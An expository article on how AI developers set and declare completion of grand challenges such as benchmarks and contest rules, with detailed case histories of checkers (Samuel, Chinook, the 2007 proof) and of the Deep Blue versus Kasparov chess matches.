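# How AI developers define and declare completion of their own grand challenges

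## The parts of a completion claim

AI developers (companies, laboratories and university teams) have often chosen a hard public goal and later announced that they had reached it. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) on September 6 that, "according to our measurements", it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition and taken the measurements itself. Developers have made similar announcements about board games, a television quiz, video games, protein structure and mathematics, and they have often controlled at least part of the test.

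### Grand challenges and success criteria

A grand challenge is a hard, public, long-running goal whose achievement should mark progress in AI or in science. In *The UK Grand Challenges Exercise*, Hoare and Milner (2004) described it as a goal that researchers announce ten or twenty years ahead, with no guarantee of success. They held that each challenge should "define its own clear criteria for success or failure". A success criterion is the stated condition for meeting the challenge. A completion claim is a developer's public statement that it has met the challenge.

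In 2003, Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* gave a longer list of requirements, including a clear measure of success that researchers can apply at any time. Hoare also described a championship chess program as "completed", a Go program at professional standard as "too difficult", and automatic translation from Russian to English as having failed in the 1960s.

Such short verdicts are possible only where people know what completion would look like. A 2002 conference of the Computing Research Association, a North American body, produced five challenges for the field, including "A teacher for every learner" and "Conquering complexity". In *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, Jensen, Lopresti and colleagues (2025) found progress on them difficult to assess, because most had no metrics and at least two had subjective goals. They want every new challenge to answer the question "How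 will we know if we succeeded?" This is hard even for their own sample challenges, which they concede do not yet fully meet their criteria. For personalized healthcare, their proposed answer is that everyone in the industry will adopt it and that errors will be "extremely rare".

Hoare had in mind goals that a large part of a research community formulates together and that commercial product development alone would be unlikely to reach. Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner, set out such communal goals for AI in a 1988 address to the field's main professional society. *Artificial Intelligence’s Grand Challenges* later reviewed them, reporting that the world-champion chess machine came quickly while self-replicating systems still needed breakthroughs. A company that sets its own challenge still states an ambition publicly, but nobody else has agreed to the criterion for completing it.

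### Seven decisions between the goal and the announcement

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule. The paper describes each benchmark as a chain in which researchers start from a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, score the answers with a metric, and make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A completion claim usually has more parts than this. In order, they are the task, the restrictions, the opponent or benchmark, the statistic, the judge, the stopping rule and the announcement.

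The task is what the system has to do. A developer that picks the task can pick one that suits its methods or makes progress easy to show. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets. Convenient items can mislead. For example, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's good score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

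Restrictions are rules that limit the task, the system or the human opponent during the test. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) asked what would make a contest between a person and a machine fair. They considered each side's information, available moves, reaction speed, practice, reference material, computing power, fatigue, nerves and common sense, and concluded that complete fairness would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Some restrictions are therefore unavoidable, and a good one preserves the purpose of the contest. For example, researchers planning soccer matches between robots and people proposed that no robot should run much faster than a human, so that spectators would accept a robot victory as a victory at soccer. But a developer that writes the restrictions can also use them to remove whatever its system cannot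 yet handle, or to keep an advantage that no human can match.

The next part of a completion claim is the standard the system must beat. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes four ways of judging a system's skill: human reviewers score its behavior, analysts inspect its program, it competes against people or other programs, or it takes a benchmark. A developer can control how high the standard is by choosing the strength of a human opponent and how much that opponent may learn about the system beforehand. Benchmarks give every entrant the same items, but Chollet warns that teams who optimize for one score take shortcuts on everything else. Winning entries on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialized for the real problem behind the contest.

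The statistic is the number used to judge success, such as games won, average score or the share of tasks completed. Someone who chooses it after seeing the data can report the most flattering one and leave out the margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

A person or a program then has to decide whether an answer is right. This takes little judgment when a chess game ends in checkmate, but much more when the output is an essay or a research plan. Most of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, while 17.1% used a language model as a grader and 13.0% used human ratings. A developer that judges its own system decides the doubtful cases, and it can favor that system without intending to cheat.

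The stopping rule sets when testing ends, which can affect whether a developer can claim success. In a game without draws, a system exactly as good as its opponent finishes ahead about 38% of the time if the two sides agree in advance to play ten games. If the developer may stop as soon as its system leads, with a limit of ten games, it can announce a lead about 75% of the time. The stopping point matters especially when results are close. TD-Gammon, IBM's backgammon program of the early 1990s, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, according to Canaan and colleagues, so one more game could have leveled the score. A developer can get a similar benefit by testing version after version in private and publishing when one succeeds.

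The announcement gives the result a name and a date. Its writer decides whether the headline describes a score, a human rival or an entire field, and how far down the restrictions appear. The press can also exaggerate a result. Canaan and colleagues collected examples of coverage, which they did not offer as a representative sample. In these examples, IBM's paper on its chess machine avoided speculation about the future of AI, while a magazine article about the match was titled "Be Afraid".

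### What a result can show

When a system wins a test, the result directly shows that this version of the system won under those rules. People usually want to conclude more, such as that the system has the general ability the test was meant to represent, or that the underlying problem is solved, with nothing important left to find. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Chollet explains why it seems so natural to infer general ability from skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, which could also be applied to many other skills. A chess program can play just as well because its engineers supplied much of the intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, describes this habit as inferring competence from performance. We expect the best Go player to be able to play on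 a board of a different size, but most game-playing systems of that period could not do so without further training.

By Chollet's rule, performance on a task is a fair measure of success if and only if the task, exactly as specified, is what we want the system to do. A company that needs a program to sort parcels can judge it by how well it sorts parcels. But performance on the task alone is not a fair measure when the developer presents the task as a milestone toward something else, as developers of game-playing systems generally have.

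A proof can close a problem. Jensen and colleagues point out that a proof about "P versus NP", a famous open question on the limits of efficient computation, would complete that challenge outright. Analysts can sometimes close a small game by working through every possible position. A match cannot close a game, however lopsided the score, because it covers only a handful of the enormous number of possible games and leaves open whether someone could play better.

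### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test personality and other traits that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account to AI and contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales. A ruler measures length directly, but a benchmark derives a number for "reasoning" from answers to particular questions, so someone has to show that those answers reflect the ability.

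*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Professional exams work tolerably well for people, who also have years of other training, but they are less informative about language models, because answering written questions is what such models do well.

Many test designers skip this work. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of the thing they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. (A second reading of 46 papers produced only moderate agreement between reviewers, so these percentages are approximate.)

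In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in the scores by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked them. Two tests of the same ability should rank the models in roughly the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings often agreed as strongly between tests with different labels as between tests with the same label. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. That score is often the only bias result that developers report with a commercial release. Among safety benchmarks, tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be a flaw, since two tests may rest on different but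 equally defensible ideas of what "bias" or "refusal" is.

So a developer can report a true score, from a test it ran honestly, and still be wrong about which ability the system has.

### The AI effect

Critics also change the criteria for success. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a chorus of critics who responded to each success, such as playing good checkers, by saying "that's not thinking". Developers have some reason to complain, because they may meet a criterion that almost everyone accepted and then be told that it never mattered.

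Part of the explanation may be that people protect their sense of being special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford. In one, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits such as personality, morality and relationships. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not give lower ratings to logic, language or the other abilities that people share with machines. This effect is milder than what McCorduck described, and it concerns ideas of human nature rather than judgments about whether a particular system has met a particular goal.

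Chollet thinks the critics often have a point. If people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence because it is one in humans, then a chess machine without general intelligence showed that the sign was unreliable, and they were right to stop using it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) presents two interpretations of each new test. It may be a way to exclude the latest machine, or it may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

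A changed criterion is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, whether a critic or a developer changes it. The timing and the stated reason are better evidence. If someone publishes a new criterion before the next test and gives a reason that would have applied equally to earlier results, that looks like ordinary learning. A change that comes after the result and favors the person who made it is more suspicious.

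### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers make the same kinds of decisions when they write rules for dangerous capabilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such capabilities to required safeguards. At least twelve companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organization METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. Most of the twelve also covered how and when to test, and all had provisions on oversight and on revising the policy. As with a success criterion, someone must choose a test for the threshold,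 judge the outcome, decide when testing is finished and announce the answer. The incentives differ because declaring a threshold crossed gives a developer new obligations, whereas declaring a grand challenge complete mostly brings praise.

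## Winning a title or proving the game: checkers

Arthur Samuel began writing a checkers program in the late 1940s to help the University of Illinois raise money for a computer. The university had put up $110,000, which was too little. Samuel and his colleagues planned to build a smaller machine, do something spectacular with it, and go back to the trustees for more. They intended to have it beat the winner of a world championship match scheduled for the next spring in a neighboring town. "How naive can one be?" Samuel wrote in his talk *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983). Nearly two years later he had a program, but the Illinois computer was still a paper design, and he left for IBM.

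### One win against Robert Nealey

At IBM, Samuel turned the program into an early machine learning experiment, in which it adjusted how it evaluated positions through experience. In 1961 the editors of an anthology asked him to contribute the program's best game, so he looked for a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The program won a single game. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) dates it to 1962, while *One Jump Ahead*, a 2007 set of slides by Schaeffer, dates it to 1963.

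IBM's research newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later built a much stronger program, disputes this in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He says Nealey had not yet won the state title and did not play in the premier events. When Schaeffer analyzed the game with his own program, he found it even until Nealey moved his last piece off the back row, which gave the computer a free king. Samuel's program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

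Nealey won the six-game rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. In the mid-1960s the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and, by Schaeffer's count, lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel mentions a draw with the champion in one further, hurried game, and writes that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

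Samuel never claimed to have completed checkers; that claim came from IBM's publicity and years of careless retelling. In 1979 an *Omni* magazine writer said that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years before, and a popular book on the brain described an improved version of Samuel's program as "virtually unbeatable". But Samuel (1977) had already written in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that neither his program nor a newer one from Duke University could yet beat the very best players. According to Schaeffer and Lake, he apologized in private letters for the belief that checkers was solved.

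Schaeffer says that this belief drove AI researchers from checkers to chess for over 25 years. In 1992 he asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his checkers proposal the year before. The official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The anecdote is good evidence that the mistake had reached funders, but weaker evidence that it caused the general move to chess, which had other attractions. Samuel himself had wanted to program chess, and chose checkers after learning how difficult chess would be and that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already working on it.

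### Chinook qualifies for a human championship

Schaeffer started the Chinook project at the University of Alberta in 1989. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, he recalled "naively" thinking he could solve the game. When he saw how large it was, he decided to beat the world champion instead.

The champion was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor from Florida. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reported that he had lost seven games since 1948, including two to Chinook. Most human opponents played him for a draw, and he had grown bored. He enjoyed Chinook's riskier play.

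Chinook earned the right to challenge for the world title under rules that its developers had not written. It entered the 1990 U.S. championship, which determined the next challenger, and finished second to Tinsley without a defeat. The American Checker Federation and the English Draughts Association then refused to sanction the match, arguing that the world championship was for humans. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, complains that this decision was retroactive. Their argument is reasonable, since a federation may want its title to identify the best human player, but the two federations should have made it before letting a program into the qualifying tournament.

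Tinsley resigned his title in protest and signed a contract to play anyway. This left the federations with a match between the best human and the official challenger but no title at stake, so they created a separate Man-Machine World Championship.

### London, 1992

The match was the best of 40 games. It had no formal rules beyond the format of earlier championships and a "gentleman's agreement" to settle problems cooperatively. Tinsley won with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Schaeffer recounts all 39 games in *Man Versus Machine*, and the details make the score harder to interpret.

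One of Tinsley's four wins was a forfeit. Chinook led by two wins to one when it stopped moving in game 18, in a position that was a theoretical draw. The hotel had left the air conditioning off overnight, and the team could not tell whether heat or a programming error was to blame. The organizers and Tinsley agreed to let the game continue on a backup machine, but the team resigned because it thought that was more sporting. The fault came back twice, and Schaeffer later suspected a software problem that could freeze the program when it tried to print its move.

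At least one of the draws was agreed without a game being played. In game 11, a program that displayed the board for the audience crashed, which also crashed Chinook. The backup machine had time only for a shallower search and selected a different move. The two sides settled the resulting dispute by declaring games 11 and 12 draws.

Chinook also changed during the match. The team added knowledge about vulnerable pieces before game 13, fixed an error that had slowed the program before game 21, and adjusted its style before games 29, 37 and 39. Schaeffer describes the Chinook of the last 12 games as a different program from that of the first 28. Human players also learn during a match, so these changes were not obviously unfair, but the score combines the results of several versions of the system.

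Without the forfeit, the players would have been level before game 39, assuming every other result stayed the same. That is a large assumption, because Tinsley would have been behind for longer and, as Schaeffer says, would have had to take more chances. By game 39, a draw was no longer enough for Chinook, and it lost while trying to win. Chinook also had some luck in the match. Tinsley missed a win in game 7, and the team later discovered that Chinook's draw in game 1 had depended on errors in its stored endgame results.

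### Boston, 1994

The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. It was again for the Man-Machine title and was to be the best of 30 games, according to *Silicon Graphics World Checkers Championship* (Lake, 1994), a notice posted on the opening day. By then, the team had corrected and enlarged Chinook's endgame data and greatly expanded its prepared openings. The team hid this work by disabling the new moves in tournaments and keeping the games of a practice match secret, so Tinsley had prepared for a weaker opponent.

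The first six games ended in draws. Tinsley then slept badly, went to the hospital for tests, and resigned the match and the title, citing his health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

Chinook legitimately became champion under the rules, but six draws are weak evidence of which player was better. About 85% of the games in London had been draws. If each game in Boston had the same chance of a draw, six in a row would happen more than a third of the time. Schaeffer and Lake concede that this was not "a satisfactory way to win a World Championship". Shorter histories tend to omit this difficulty. In its project summary, for example, the University of Alberta writes that Chinook lost in 1992 "but became Champion in 1994" and does not mention the illness.

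The later results are better evidence of Chinook's strength. The program drew one match with Don Lafferty, one of the best remaining players, and beat him in another with one win, no losses and 31 draws. Schaeffer and Lake count one loss in its last 242 games against leading opponents. In November 1996 it won a U.S. national tournament with 30 of a possible 32 points, according to the University of Alberta's *Historical News*. By then the team had a strong case that Chinook was better than any living player. But the team could never show that Chinook was better than Tinsley, and some checkers players continued to say that it was not.

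### Three degrees of "solved"

By 1996 Schaeffer had returned to his original goal. He and Lake distinguished between solving checkers "publicly", as the press thought Samuel had done; "practically", with a program that is better than all humans but can still lose; and "provably". They considered the practical solution more or less done. For the provable one, they used definitions from Victor Allis's 1994 thesis, which depend on a game's value, meaning its result when neither player makes a mistake.

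- A game is **ultra-weakly solved** when somebody has determined the value of the starting position. This need not come with a way to play. In Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides, the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.
- A game is **weakly solved** when there is also a strategy that achieves this value from the start against any opponent.
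- A game is **strongly solved** when such a strategy exists for every possible position, as in tic-tac-toe.

The last two definitions require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise chess would already count as solved, because a known search method would find the answer given unlimited time.

This change of criterion was fairly respectable. The new criterion was harder than the old one, Schaeffer and Lake published it more than a decade before they could meet it, and they risked failing to meet it. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* lists an unsuccessful attempt, after which the team put the project on hold until 2001.

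### How the 2007 proof works

In 2007 Schaeffer and seven colleagues proved that checkers is a draw, weakly solving the game. Their method worked from both ends.

The computers worked backward from the end of the game. If only one piece is left on the board, its owner has won. For positions with two pieces, the computers examined every legal move. A position is a win if some move leads to a known loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a known win for the opponent. The computers repeated this until they could find no more wins or losses, and the positions left over were draws. They did the same for three pieces, four pieces and so on, looking up the result of each capture in the lists they had already finished. By 2005 they had computed the exact value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. The compressed data took up 237 gigabytes.

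The forward search started from the opening. One program managed a tree of moves and replies, chose positions that seemed likely to advance the proof, and sent them to about 50 computers. Each computer first ran Chinook for around 15 seconds and, if that did not settle the position's result, ran a slower search designed to find proofs. Chinook's estimates of who stood better could be wrong, so the team used them only to organize the work. The managing program first built a provisional proof by treating a large estimated advantage as a win, then repeatedly raised the threshold until only proven wins counted.

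The two searches met because checkers players must capture when they can. Captures soon reduce a line of play to ten pieces, where the computer can look up the result and pass it back up the tree. To show that Black can always draw, the proof needs one good move whenever it is Black's turn, but it must cover every reply by White. A second argument, with the roles reversed, shows that White can always draw too.

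For example, suppose Black opens by moving from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies. One forces Black to capture, and the team's search showed that the resulting position is a draw. The other six give Black at least a draw, so White can do no better than draw, and Black's opening move is worth a draw. The team then showed that none of Black's six other opening moves wins. It needed to analyze only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

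Checkers has 500,995,484,682,338,672,639 possible positions, or about 5 × 10²⁰. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ of them, which is fewer than one in three million even with the endgame positions added. The total includes many positions that no real game could reach. Schaeffer and Lake had estimated that fewer than 10¹⁸ could matter in reasonable play, but the search covered only a small part of those too.

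### What the proof leaves open

Checkers is still not strongly solved. Nobody has proved whether most positions with more than ten pieces are a win, a loss or a draw. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof guarantees that the program will not lose, but it may not show how to win.

The game in the proof also differs from the one Tinsley played. Games in serious tournaments begin with three moves drawn at random, because experts find the normal starting position dull. The proof covers the normal start and some of these openings. Schaeffer concluded that "Chinook will never lose", but this is guaranteed only from the openings the proof covers.

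He also hoped to settle the old question of whether the machine was better than Tinsley. He reasoned that it must be, because a perfect program never loses and even Tinsley sometimes did. This argument holds for a program that uses the 2007 proof, at least from the normal starting position, but the program that played Tinsley in Boston had no such proof and could still make mistakes.

Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist at Maastricht University, told Scientific American that the result would not help players much until researchers could turn it into rules that a person can follow.

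### Checking the proof without its authors

Much of what we know about game 18 comes from Schaeffer, and nobody can replay that afternoon in London to check his account. But the team put the proof online, where a doubter could choose any move for the opponent and see whether the program still reached a draw. In 2005, when the team had a tentative proof for one opening, it asked checkers players to look for flaws and admitted that some lines, with huge material advantages, did not yet go far enough to prove the win.

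Outsiders could check the endgame data by recomputing it, which mattered because Chinook's earlier data had contained errors. The University of Alberta's *Thank You* page credits Ed Gilbert, Gilbert Dodgen and Ed Trice with verifying the databases. Gilbert explained in an interview with The Checker Maven that he also built his own databases for positions with up to five pieces on each side.

Accepting the proof still required some trust. The complete proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the team saved only the top of the tree, about ten million positions, and had its software recompute the rest on request, at roughly two minutes a search. A skeptic had to rely on that software or write a replacement, whereas a computer-checked proof in mathematics includes every step in a form that a separate program can verify. Van den Herik, who had seen the details, called the result "close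 to 100 percent" certain, partly because, he said, Schaeffer "has never published anything that was not completely true."

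## Fixing the terms of a single match: chess

Nobody has solved chess the way Schaeffer's team solved checkers. The computing historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, estimates that a typical master's game lasts 84 turns with about 38 legal moves at each, which allows more than 10¹³² different games. A claim to have completed the chess challenge therefore has to rest on results against opponents, and its strength depends on the terms of those contests.

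### Criteria from before the machines

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, wrote a lecture, given by Simon, with four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. The first was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The others concerned an important new theorem, music that critics would admire, and psychological theories in the form of computer programs. Simon said the chess programs of the day handled only the rudiments of the game.

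The chess prediction was easy to check because it had a deadline and named a title that neither Simon nor Newell could award. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Strictly speaking, the prediction has never come true, because winning a privately arranged match does not make anyone world champion. Simon later judged the predictions generously. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

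The Fredkin Prize restated the goal without a deadline. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin established it in 1980, offering $100,000 to the first program to defeat a reigning world champion (Peterson 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). The Chessprogramming wiki also records two smaller prizes for earlier milestones. Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine, won $5,000 as the first to reach master status, and Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, won $10,000. The wiki gives the condition for the second prize as international master status, while Time magazine gives it as a grandmaster rating. In practice, a program needed a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games.

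*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the technical paper by the team that won the top prize, states that the program had to beat the champion in a "regulation match". Six games turned out to be enough, about a quarter of the number needed for the intermediate prize.

IBM did not choose the criterion. The prize was already nine years old when IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989, after they had worked on Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon. But "regulation match" left many terms open, and IBM and the champion, Garry Kasparov, had to agree on them.

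### Philadelphia, 1996

An outside professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery, hosted the first match. Hsu (1995) announced in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* that IBM had accepted the society's invitation to play six games at the regular time control. Deep Blue won the first game. Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the match 4–2, with three wins and two draws in the other five games.

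Deep Blue chose its moves by building a tree of possible moves and replies. It used a method called minimax, which scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming that each side always picks its best option. A general-purpose IBM computer searched the upper part of the tree, and custom chips searched the last few levels and scored the positions.

After the defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough but the scoring needed improvement. Campbell and colleagues report that it raised the number of features in the scoring from around 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix specific problems from the 1996 games, and more than doubled the number of chips, to 480. IBM also hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu gives an example of his advice. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open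 column, but Benjamin pointed out that it can be better to line pieces up on a closed column and open it at the best moment. The team built a bonus for this into the new chip.

### New York, 1997

The rematch ran from May 3 to May 11, 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws. Kasparov resigned the sixth after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. That summer Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joseph Hoane split the Fredkin Prize, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

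IBM's company history *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. This is accurate, but time controls only limit how long each side may think, and the match differed from ordinary tournament chess in other ways.

Deep Blue's team could change the program between games, as Chinook's team had done in London. Fine noted in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, a report for MSNBC, that competitive rules would have forbidden this and required IBM to make the machine's earlier games available. IBM's team knew Kasparov's published games from his whole career, while Kasparov could study only six tournament games by the full machine, all played by the 1996 version. A smaller model, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibitions.

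This probably mattered in the last game, which decided the match. On his seventh move Kasparov advanced a pawn, which allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for a strong attack. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, guessed that he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. But Kasparov later said, as quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he had expected the machine to retreat, because computers did not sacrifice a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Hsu also thinks it was a gamble, and says that other programs of the time went on to lose from that position. The IBM team had examined the position with a grandmaster about two months earlier and knew that the new Deep Blue evaluated it favorably. Recent games might have warned Kasparov that this machine rated such attacks more highly, but he also had safer moves available.

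IBM also sponsored the 1997 match in which it was competing. It put up $1.1 million, of which $700,000 went to the winner, and it paid all the officials who were supposed to be impartial. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity but thought concern about this arrangement was fair. They added that Kasparov had not minded in 1996, when he won. The comparison is not exact, since a professional society had issued the invitation that year. IBM estimated that the 1997 match brought it $500 million of free publicity.

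Schaeffer and Plaat raised another objection, writing that IBM "bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it". Schaeffer's own program had qualified to play Tinsley through a tournament, but Deep Blue had never faced the series of strong opponents that a human challenger must beat. Still, Kasparov had agreed to all of this beforehand, and he wrote soon afterward that he was at fault for accepting the conditions.

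### How much six games can show

Suppose two equally strong players each win a quarter of their games against each other, and half of their games are drawn. Each game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, with the first player scoring half a point for each head. Two heads (a win) come up a quarter of the time, one head (a draw) half the time, and no heads (a loss) a quarter of the time.

Six games make twelve tosses, with 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences. The match ends level when exactly six tosses are heads, which happens in 924 of them. The remaining 3,172 sequences divide equally between the players:

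(4,096 − 924) / 2 = 1,586, and 1,586 / 4,096 ≈ 39%.

A machine exactly as good as Kasparov would have won the match about 39% of the time. Deep Blue won by the smallest possible margin, so its victory is weak evidence that it was the better player.

An equal player could still have won a longer match. Each player's chance of winning rises to about 44% over 24 games, because ties become rarer. But the size of the lead becomes more informative. At the same scoring rate, Deep Blue would have won a 24-game match 14–10, and an equal player does at least that well only about 16% of the time. Over 60 games the score would have been 35–25, which an equal player matches or beats about 4% of the time.

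Longer matches also favor the stronger player. Someone who wins 36% of the games, draws 48% and loses 16% will win about 67% of six-game matches, 76% of ten-game matches and 90% of 24-game matches.

The calculation assumes that one game does not affect the next. This is doubtful here, because the program could change and because Kasparov said the second game had left "a scar in my memory". Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess overall but failed to convert his chances. Over the 12 games of both matches, he scored 6½ points to the machines' 5½, though the two machines were quite different.

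### Kasparov's complaints

Kasparov's most serious suspicion was that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. In the second game, the machine played a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the best human players could find, instead of a queen move that would have won material. Yet near the end it missed a way for Kasparov to force a draw, and he resigned because he had missed it too.

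According to Schaeffer and Plaat, other chess programmers could easily explain why Deep Blue found the bishop move but missed the draw. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, instead of its usual three. It first ranked the queen move higher, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept most of the advantage without allowing him that play. The search was deep enough to find all of this, but the drawing line was a little too long for it. Campbell was furious at the accusation, and Kasparov offered no evidence for it beyond the moves themselves.

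The machine's logs would have been better evidence. Kasparov wanted an independent arbiter to examine them. Fine reported that IBM's programmers agreed to seal the daily printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them. Later in May, Kasparov wrote that he still lacked a complete set. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a June 2003 forum post of the log for game 2. By then the log could do little to settle the dispute, because IBM had held it for years, which made it weaker evidence than a copy taken by an arbiter on the day of the game.

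IBM's secrecy made matters worse. On the day of the last game, The New York Times reported that the company had hired more grandmasters as advisers and had denied doing so. The rules allowed IBM to use them between games, but if the report was right, the denial gave Kasparov a reason to distrust IBM's other assurances. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, complained that such secrecy was highly unusual for a research project.

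Kasparov then demanded a rematch of ten games over 20 days, with an independent organizer and the logs of ten Deep Blue games provided in advance, but IBM declined. The four extra games would have improved the evidence only modestly, but the logs and the independent organizer would have dealt with most of his complaints.

Hsu tried to arrange a match himself after leaving IBM in 1999. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a chess column, summarized his open letter about the attempt. Hsu had bought the rights to the chess chip and written to Kasparov's agent, who eventually answered that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way". Hsu concluded that Kasparov had backed down from his own challenge. But this refusal is not equivalent to IBM's, because IBM already had a machine that could play and Hsu had yet to build his. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) described a talk in which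 Hsu proposed a chess card for an ordinary PC, to be ready in 2001 or 2002.

### What happened to Deep Blue

Accounts conflict about what happened to Deep Blue after the match. Ensmenger writes that IBM disassembled it immediately, while IBM says that it retired to the Smithsonian. According to a Reuters story from five years later, which survives as CIOL's *IBM Deep Blue shifted to museum*, IBM used the computer for database research for four years, retired it, and then gave one of its two towers to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. The Computer History Museum in California lists the other tower in its catalog entry *Deep Blue*. So IBM ended the chess project at once but kept using the computer until about 2001.

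Ending the project protected the result, because Deep Blue could no longer lose a rematch and other grandmasters could not look for its weaknesses. Its six games were too few even for an official chess rating. IBM was free to stop and had met the Fredkin condition, but its decision left the public with a one-point win as the final evidence on whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov. DeepMind later retired its Go program, AlphaGo, after a famous victory too.

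Other programs soon settled the broader question of whether a computer could outplay the best humans. In 2005 Hsu told the Computer History Museum that Kasparov and his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, had since failed to beat programs running on PC-class machines. Today's best chess programs are stronger than any human champion. IBM's claim therefore soon became indisputable, if it was not already. These results don't show who was stronger in May 1997, because the later programs had better software and faster hardware.

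### Chess as a model organism

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly used in much early genetics research. Fruit flies bred quickly and suited laboratory life, so geneticists concentrated on questions they could study in flies and neglected others, such as how embryos develop. Ensmenger argues that chess had a similar effect on AI.

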